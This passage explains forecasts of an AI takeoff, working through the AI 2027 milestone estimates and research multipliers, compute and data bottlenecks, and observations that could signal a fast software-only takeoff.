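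In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead guessed how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more compute. They then divided that time by a research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI makes software progress. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which matches a lab's best programmer but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. Their SAR is more demanding than the later definition, because it requires 30 times as many AI agents as the lab has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median, on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in every kind of mental work.

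| Step | Time for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. At a multiplier of 25, 19 years of human research would take about nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. If the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each bit of progress, the whole step takes

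(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years

which matches the published median. The same calculation gives 0.16 years for the last step, also as published.

The median for the whole takeoff was about a year, but the uncertainty was enormous. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Much of this comes from one guess, the time humans would take to improve an AI from the level of a median researcher to that of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 5 years, with an interval from 1 to 25. Because they assume the following step needs twice as many doublings of effort, an error grows when they carry it forward:

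| Median to best researcher | Best researcher to superintelligent researcher |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 5 years | 19 years |
| 25 years | about 390 years |

A 25-fold range becomes a 170-fold range, before anyone has considered how much AI would speed up the work.

The multipliers are also mostly informed guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways. Listing every way a SAR could help and multiplying the effects gave 417, which they rejected as too high. Combining several small surveys gave 26. Adjusting a survey of five current or former employees of frontier labs, who had imagined 30 fast AI copies of every colleague, gave 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 is less reassuring because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which came from the forecasters' own survey of eight people. The multipliers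 of 250 and 2,000 come from extending estimates of differences between human researchers far beyond the human range.

The later models are equally sensitive to their assumptions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a toy model by Davidson that leads to superintelligence in around a year. But this result applies only if a software-only singularity happens, so it forecasts how fast one would be and can't help settle the dispute over whether one will happen.

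*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the wider economy. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the equations reach infinite growth (a singularity) within six years. Feedback from the rest of the economy could therefore produce a takeoff even if software alone could not, though probably over years rather than months.

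### Would a shortage of compute slow takeoff?

The derivation of r assumed that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, but it wouldn't if they had to wait for chips to run experiments. Jones (2025), an economist, treats the strength of such bottlenecks as one of the main factors in how much AI can accelerate any field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

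Redwood's formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. If effort is proportional to labour^0.55 and experiment compute stays fixed, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is above about 1.8, instead of 1. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take over four years at r = 2, instead of 20 months, and more than seven years at r = 1.5, instead of 26 months.

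This may be too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the compute many experiments need. If a lab can train an equally capable test model with half the compute, its chips can run twice as many such tests. If that were true of all experiments, the threshold for r would return to 1. The savings are hardest to get for algorithms whose benefits appear only in very large models, because testing them properly still takes very large runs.

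Researchers' opinions suggest that limited compute would greatly reduce the benefit of faster labour but not eliminate it. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier labs, where research uses more compute. Redwood's exponent implies 35%. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be. The researcher would still progress about seven times as fast as now (30 × 22%).

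AI researchers could also waste less compute. They could check code for bugs before a run, watch every experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear, and design smaller tests. A lab could temporarily give all its chips to its most promising project, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that such changes would let a superhuman coder speed up software progress 5.8-fold, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and rounded this down to 5. The estimate is somewhat suspect, because the same approach produced the figure of 417 for a SAR.

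The largest potential saving is from better research taste. An AI that chose the right experiment more often would need to run fewer of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the limits of intelligence would allow an AI to choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans, because they see no sharp drop in returns among top researchers. Their evidence from conversations, salaries and their survey is weak support for so large a number, since all of it concerns differences among people.

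Anthropic's recent progress is evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson notes that this progress doesn't test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would arise in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

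A fast takeoff is possible even on the moderate view. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold each year, which means it doubles about every 4.6 months. If compute capped progress at five times that pace and research could stay at the cap, ten doublings would take about nine months. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff therefore has to assume that the cap is low or that returns diminish steeply, not just that there is a bottleneck.

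Data might be harder to get than compute. ronbodkin cites the writer Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy. If so, AI could improve very quickly at AI research but much more slowly at everything else, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could arrive long after a SAR.

### Signs of a fast takeoff

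*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists observations that would make its author expect such a takeoff. The table pairs several of these observations with the main reason an outsider might misread each one.

| Sign | Strength | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies approach their limit | strong | the lab may have moved chips from customers to research |
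| A trial or study isolates the effect of extra research labour | strong | results from other settings may not apply to a frontier lab |
| Academics or other groups with few chips keep making large advances | strong | leading labs may already have made the same discoveries |
| A lab with less compute keeps up with its rivals through talent | medium | it may devote more of its compute to research |
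| AI makes coding much faster | weak | research taste may be the main limit after full automation |

The most direct sign of a feedback loop would be a steadily shrinking doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, but other things could shrink it too. Suppose a lab's doubling time falls from eight months to six. Under Redwood's formula, the cause could be AI making staff 1.7 times as fast, or the lab using 1.9 times as much experiment compute as the old trend required. Only the first would be evidence of a feedback loop. An outsider who knows neither the lab's staffing nor its experiment compute can't tell which it was, and would also have to rule out a shorter release lag.

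A limit on chip supplies would help only if the outsider could see how labs use their chips. A lab that raised research's share of its compute from 30% to 60% would double its experiment compute without buying more chips. That alone would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. Such a shift can't continue for long, so several years of acceleration on a nearly fixed stock of chips would be much better evidence than several months.

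Advances by groups with little compute would suggest that a software takeoff needs few large experiments. For instance, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) developed on small models might work just as well on large ones. Progress at Chinese labs short of chips would also be evidence of this, but outsiders would first have to show that it didn't come from distilling stronger models.

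Advance evidence about diminishing returns is harder to find. The post's author would be somewhat encouraged by a steady interval between major inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, or by proof that the brain uses a far more efficient learning method. But researchers often recognise a major invention only years later, and today's pace is weak evidence about ideas nobody has tried to find.

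One commenter on the post argues that even good data on human research could be irrelevant. Superintelligence may depend on a mental ability that AI can eventually expand but people can't, such as learning from far fewer experiments. Measuring research before that point would be like using the years before COVID-19 to predict how fast it would spread. The author replies that early AI systems doing research, especially under human management, will probably work much like a large human workforce, so today's returns to research should help predict the first stage. The objection is strongest for later stages, and it means that a slow start would not rule out a sudden acceleration.

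The author expected some evidence within a year of writing and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. If a SAR arrives in 2027, takeoff could be over before 2030. Labs could provide better evidence sooner. Davidson wants them to publish how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale of compute, which would remove the distortion from larger training runs. Existing transparency laws don't generally require this. A lab could publish the efficiency gain as a single number without describing the algorithms. To estimate r from that number, outsiders would also need to know how fast the lab's research staff and experiment compute had grown.
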